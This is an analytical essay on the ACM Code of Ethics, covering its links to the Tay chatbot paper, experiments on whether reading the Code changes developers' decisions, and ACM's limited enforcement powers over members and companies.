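- Developers should be exceptionally open about what they don't know about the system.
- Developers should do more testing and filtering than for other software, and wait longer before the public feels its effects.

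The authors also said that, at a minimum, people should have monitored Tay closely during its first day, and claimed that the public would then have seen none of the offensive behaviour. That would be true only if someone had approved each tweet before it appeared. Watching the account and reacting quickly would have reduced the harm, but some of the offensive tweets would still have gone out.

Miller and colleagues' example of a safer design, the social media platform Candid, is also less reassuring than they thought. Candid used learning software to score users' posts and held back the worst ones. They argued that any harm would fall only on the person whose post was blocked. But Candid was a content filter, and the Blocker Plus case shows that a corrupted filter can hide whole topics from thousands of people. The appeal process they proposed for Candid, in which developers would use borderline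 posts to guide the learning, was a better protection.

Tay predates the 2018 Code but is a good test of it. Microsoft couldn't reliably predict what Tay would learn, so under 2.5 it would have had to reassess the risk frequently or not deploy. It took Tay down within a day, so it could claim to have complied. Miller and colleagues dismissed the shutdown as reactive and wondered whether Microsoft was responding to the tweets or to the outcry over them. The stronger charge under the 2018 text is that Microsoft didn't take enough care beforehand, since people's habit of abusing things online was well known. But Microsoft did filter and test, and the Code doesn't specify how much of either would have been enough. The paper's four requirements are more demanding, and a developer could check most of them before release.

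### Did the Tay paper influence the Code?

Some of the paper's language is close to the Code's. Its phrase for software that "changes its program" nearly defines the "self-changing systems" in Drafts 2 and 3. The heading for the four requirements, "Extraordinary Responsibilities of Learning Software Developers", resembles the "extraordinary care" in Principle 2.5.

The dates don't clearly show which text influenced the other. Draft 2 already contained both phrases in April 2017. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) published the paper that September in *SIGCAS Computers and Society*, an ACM publication, and the ORBIT Journal version followed in October. They had consulted some of their sources in 2016, so they may have had the argument ready before Draft 2, but they may equally have taken the wording from the draft.

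Both texts could also reflect views that the three had held for years. In 2008 they wrote that designers of software agents that learn "need to take great care", and in 2011 they wanted developers to limit their use of "self-modifying code" and keep such agents "boringly predictable". Wolf and Miller worked on both the paper and the Code, which makes some connection plausible, but similar wording and close dates don't prove influence in either direction.

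The adopted Code differs more from the paper than the drafts did because its term also covers frozen models, which don't meet Miller and colleagues' definition of learning software. Tay and Blocker Plus fit both the Code's term and the paper's definition.

### Judging companies by a code for individuals

Wolf kept writing about AI with the same two co-authors. In *Ethical Issues From Emerging AI Applications*, Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller (2024) concluded that AI applications continue a worrying trend in which computing widens differences in power. In *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust*, Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2024) examined how chatbots built on generative AI affect the assumptions behind definitions of trust. As of September 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed no work by Wolf published after 2024.

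In *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics*, Wolf and Flick (2024) pointed out that the Code is directed at individual ACM members and doesn't apply to companies. They imagined ACM investigating Alphabet over YouTube's recommendation system, which they said tends to lead people to some of the most extreme content on the site. It is unclear who would interview employees, whether they could talk without fear of retaliation, or what sanction would be reasonable.

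Their argument also creates a difficulty for ACM, which concludes in its case studies that "Blocker Plus failed to demonstrate the necessary caution" and that its makers violated the Code. Those conclusions are useful for teaching, as ACM intended. But to apply the Code as Wolf and Flick describe it, a reader would have to know who designed the feedback feature, who approved the release, and whether anyone on the team objected. ACM gives none of those details. It attributes only one decision to particular people, the leaders' choice to keep the corrupted model running.

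## Whether the code changes what professionals do

Wolf had told InformationWeek that members should be able to take the Code to an employer. The Google employees who objected to the drone work on Project Maven succeeded without it. In early June 2018, a few weeks before ACM adopted the Code, Google told its staff that it would end its part in the programme.

For the Code to help in the way Wolf described, a professional has to know it, see that it applies to the work at hand and raise it with a manager, who then has to take it seriously. ACM planned to help with the early steps through case studies and an advice column called Ask an Ethicist. The experiments on the Code so far have tested only whether people answer hypothetical questions differently after seeing it.

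### An experiment with students and developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers such questions. They adapted a 1998 experiment in which Cleek and Leonard found that a corporate code made no significant difference to business students' decisions.

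The researchers first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions at work, but the interviewees struggled to remember any or were uncomfortable discussing them. So they turned to Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six topics. They wrote short scenarios based on the posts, added some from the 1998 experiment, and tested them on nine graduate students. They kept 11, favouring those the students had disagreed about, because people can settle easy cases without a code.

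Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. They told one group, 34 students and 56 professionals, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group, 29 students and 49 professionals, that the backbone was the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The students saw Draft 2 because they took part before ACM finished the Code.

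For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One vignette resembled a real dispute over self-driving car code that an engineer took home from Waymo. Participants could copy data to a personal drive and work on it at home, or stay late at the office. No students shown the Code chose to copy the data, and only one in the control group did, so the Code could hardly have made a difference.

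McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. The result was the same when they excluded two students who had barely looked at the Code.

### What the result leaves open

The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a real effect. On the vignette about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students shown the Code chose option A (28%), compared with 15 of the 34 in the control group (44%). The gap is about 16 points, with a rough 95% interval from -7 to +40. The results are therefore compatible with the Code lowering the share of students who choose option A by as much as 40 points, having no effect, or raising it slightly. The researchers would have needed about 130 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points.

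Chance can just as easily produce an apparent effect. On one vignette about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals shown the Code chose option A, against 28 of the 56 in the control group. On its own, that difference of 21 percentage points, with a rough interval of 3 to 40, would look like a real effect. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, 11 each for professionals and students, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no real effect. After they corrected for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The students' answers to the same vignette hardly differed (45% and 47%), which also suggests that the difference among professionals was due to chance.

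The design has other limits, some of which McNamara and colleagues pointed out. The study measured what people said they would do, and it gave them only two options, while real dilemmas usually offer more. The control group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study compared the Code with a general reminder. Because the imaginary company had already adopted the Code, participants did not have to use it to persuade a reluctant boss, which was the use Wolf had in mind.

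The experiment also has little bearing on AI. The six topics from Stack Exchange were reporting problems, user data, intellectual property, code quality, honesty to customers, and managing people and time, and the remaining vignettes came from the business experiment. None of the six topics is machine learning, so the results can't show whether developers who read Principle 2.5 take more care with it.

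Students who said they recognised a real scandal in one vignette did answer differently. The vignette asked whether participants would write software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggested that showing developers the consequences of similar decisions might work better than a code. That is plausible, but knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and anyone who recognised the scandal also knew which answer would look bad.

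The professionals' answers to the same vignette are more worrying. Forty-two of the 105 said they would write the software, and seeing the Code made no significant difference.

In the NC State press release *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, Murphy-Hill called keeping the Code up to date "admirable" and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. COPE members do not seem to have published a reply.

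### Newer evidence

A larger trial had a similar result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see or not see a multimedia version of the 2018 Code. Both groups then answered questions about ethical dilemmas and their own moral conduct. The researchers found no evidence that their answers differed.

With 225 people in two equal groups, the margin of error on a typical yes-or-no question is about 13 points either way, so a small effect remains possible. But a large effect from simply seeing the Code looks unlikely, since two teams have failed to find one. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues called their method "passive" and recommended testing more active exposure. A term-long course in which students argue over cases would be one example, and neither trial tested anything like it.

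There is less evidence about people who build AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI guidelines, cited the experiment by McNamara and colleagues and added that engineers have neither systematic training in ethics nor the power within their organisations to raise concerns. The situation seems similar seven years later. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that data on how organisations apply AI ethics guidelines remain limited, and describes a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries. Most respondents recognised principles such as transparency and privacy, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

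*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, adds that people who recognise a value do not always prioritise it in daily work. In the surveys it covers, practitioners consistently ranked privacy as the most important concern. Privacy law is also strong, which suggests that regulation gets practitioners' attention, though the surveys can't separate the law's effect from other reasons to care about privacy.

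Developers now also write instructions for AI agents that program on their behalf. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 files of such instructions from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a close reading of 702 sampled passages about ethics, they found 30 kinds of ethical consideration, which developers had turned into concrete rules. The rules mostly concerned developers, maintainers and other project members, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. The rules' scope is also much narrower than that of Principle 1.1 of the Code, which treats everybody as a stakeholder in computing. Gao and Banyongrakkul did not test whether the agents obey the rules.

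None of this research on AI practitioners measures whether the ACM Code changes what they do.

### How well-meaning developers cause harm

Gotterbarn and Wolf did not mention the 2018 experiment in the slides for their 2020 talk, but the result probably would not have surprised them. They mocked "ethics theater", in which a company posts a list of principles on a wall or employees use it as a coaster. They also complained that people treat "learning ethics" as signing a form to confirm they sat through the training.

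Gotterbarn and Wolf's doubts about the many new AI codes were partly about trust. Right after the slides on those codes, they compared technology companies to sellers of snake oil. In their comparison, a company says it knows its system best, announces that the system passed every test, and refuses to show anyone the tests because they are proprietary. They cited voting machines in South Carolina that recorded more votes than there were voters. The comparison is an effective criticism of a company that writes its own AI code and judges itself by it. It is less effective as an argument for the ACM Code, because ACM doesn't inspect companies' systems either.

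Most of the talk was about why decent people build harmful things. Gotterbarn and Wolf blamed a habit they called "competent completion", in which developers concentrate on making a complex system work and stop when it does. Their example was a Japanese bidet with a Bluetooth app. It met its specification, on time and within budget, but they counted it as a failure, citing the Code's principle on security.

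Gotterbarn and Wolf took another explanation, the "Fatal Premise", from the software engineer Tom DeMarco. People believe that evil is done by evil people and that they themselves are good, so they conclude they needn't worry about ethics. Gotterbarn and Wolf also described "framing out", where a team focuses on profit or a deadline and stops considering the people outside that frame. Managers make this worse when they reward the number of lines written or errors found, since a thousand lines of buggy code then count for more than a hundred good ones.

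If this account is right, handing developers a code will do little by itself, because those who think of themselves as good won't see why they need it. Gotterbarn and Wolf wanted ethics to become part of ordinary work instead:

- Teams should pick out the principles relevant to a project and write them into the plan and the requirements. Regular reminders should replace the annual 15-minute training.
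- Interviewers should test whether candidates notice ethical problems. They might ask what would worry a candidate about a ventilator timer that switches off for three hours after 22 hours of use.
- Line managers should ask in frequent reviews who a project affects and whether anything about it is worrying, and should keep these reviews separate from pay.
- Companies should let employees raise concerns internally without retribution.

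They also had advice for an employee whose boss asks for something wrong. Besides quitting quietly or leading a public protest, the employee can explain how the company would benefit from not doing it, or ask whether anyone who found out would sue. This is close to what Wolf told InformationWeek, except that the employee appeals to the company's interests, which may persuade a manager who doesn't care about the Code.

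The slides cite psychological research on self-deception to support the Fatal Premise, but they offer no evidence that the recommended habits reduce harm. Gotterbarn and Wolf claimed that time spent on ethics "pays dividends" through loyal staff and trusting customers. That may be true at some companies, but a company that profits from a harmful product has a reason to ignore the advice.

### A profession without licences

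Doctors can lose their licence for serious misconduct. In their 2024 paper on misapplying codes of ethics, Wolf and Flick pointed out that computing has nothing similar, so it is not a profession in the strict sense. Nobody needs a licence to write software, and the public can't ask a board to strike off a programmer for bad or unethical work.

The drafters of the ACM Code addressed it to all computing professionals, but ACM can hold only its members to it, and they are a small share of the profession. The IEEE Computer Society, the other large international body, claims about 375,000 "community members", who are subject to a shorter code that the society doesn't promote much. Wolf and Flick estimate that the two bodies together represent no more than half a million people.

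Wolf and Flick considered applying the codes to everyone who publishes in the two organisations' journals. More people would learn about the codes, and the threat of losing the right to publish would matter to academics, though much less to a developer in industry who never writes papers. They also asked whether codes written entirely in English reflect international values. They cited the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work as a reason to think the values may be widely shared, and proposed working with national societies.

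Wolf and Flick were also concerned that people apply the Code to companies. They objected to a 2023 commentary in which Aaditeshwar Seth wanted the Code to embrace goals such as equality and overturning unjust social structures. Seth had used failures by companies and governments to show what the Code lacked, and Wolf and Flick replied that it was never designed for such bodies. Their reply answers only part of the criticism, because companies act through people and the Code already has a section on leaders. A corporate failure can therefore still reveal a duty that the Code should have included for individuals.

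ACM could publicly criticise a company for the harm its products cause. Wolf and Flick expected the company to retaliate, because large technology firms give ACM and IEEE conferences a lot of money and other support. They also feared a two-tier system in which generous sponsors would face less scrutiny than other firms.

Wolf and Flick preferred a system of "name and praise". Companies might join a professional body on condition that they commit to high ethical standards, and the body would identify those that follow good practices and check that the practices work. They acknowledged that this has limits too. Sponsorship could distort praise as easily as blame, since a conference organiser has a motive to commend a sponsor, so the checking would have to be independent for the praise to mean much.

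### What ACM can do to a member

Anyone who belongs to ACM or one of its special interest groups can face a complaint under the Code. Under the procedures in force in 2022, the complainant normally had 180 days to file. COPE's chair decided whether to take up the complaint and could also start one. ACM then made a preliminary inquiry, which it tried to finish within six months. The chair consulted ACM's chief executive and decided whether the member had broken the Code.

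The penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. ACM could suspend members, send them to counselling, or bar them from its conferences, volunteer posts and publications. A member who rejected the chair's recommendation could get a hearing before the ACM Council or, if the chair offered it, a three-member panel of the Council. The Council had to find a violation more likely than not, and at least three-quarters of all its members had to agree. The member could then appeal to the president.

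These penalties can hurt a researcher who depends on ACM's conferences and journals. They have less force in industry, where an expelled member can keep the same job. ACM can't fine anyone, withdraw a product or compensate a victim, and it has no procedure under the Code for complaints against a company. Its chair and chief executive could also decline or postpone a complaint if the case was before a court or mattered more to another organisation. Many disputes about a large AI product would probably meet one of those conditions.

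ACM conducts few investigations under the Code. In *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, its committee on disclosure reported 5 to 10 complaints under the Code each year since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to pursue. ACM has about 100,000 members, so that is at most one investigation a year for every 20,000 members. Complaints about publications, such as plagiarism, were more common, at about 100 a year.

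The procedures were also largely confidential, so other members learned little from the cases. The disclosure committee proposed telling more people about serious violations, including the offender's employer in some cases. ACM's lawyers warned that the risk of a defamation claim would be "significant". Wolf took part in the consultation on this policy. COPE finished updating the Code's enforcement policy in March 2024.

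### Wolf's later work on the committee

Wolf went from co-chair of COPE to its sole chair, with Flick as vice chair and Gotterbarn as past chair. Much of the job was handling complaints. In the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for the year to June 2024, Wolf reported one regular committee meeting and "dozens" of meetings about complaints.

Wolf and Flick were exploring how to apply the Code to people outside ACM, and Wolf and Gotterbarn were studying its role in AI ethics. Each project had a budget of $5,000. Wolf and Gotterbarn were also preparing twelve articles to support the Code. COPE planned workshops using the Proactive CARE method for computing professionals less confident about ethics. Wolf wrote that COPE wanted to reach practitioners and help change corporate cultures, but as far as the committee knew, only 4 of its 21 members worked in industry.

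COPE had more success with other professional societies. IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, adopted the Code as its own. In June 2024 Gotterbarn began working with BCS, the British computing society, on possibly adopting it too, and with UNESCO on using the Code in a framework for AI accountability. If more societies adopted the Code, it would cover more people, but each society would still have to enforce it.

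ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, announced ten task forces in *Communications of the ACM*, including one to promote the Code and investigate how it might become relevant to companies. Wolf offered COPE's help. Ioannidis was about to leave office by May 2026 (Crick, 2026), and ACM does not seem to have extended the Code to companies.

Wolf's term as chair was due to end on 30 June 2026, and ACM does not appear to have announced a successor. Wolf listed no project to rewrite the Code in the 2023-24 report, and there is no public sign that a revision has begun since. The 2018 text appears to remain in force.
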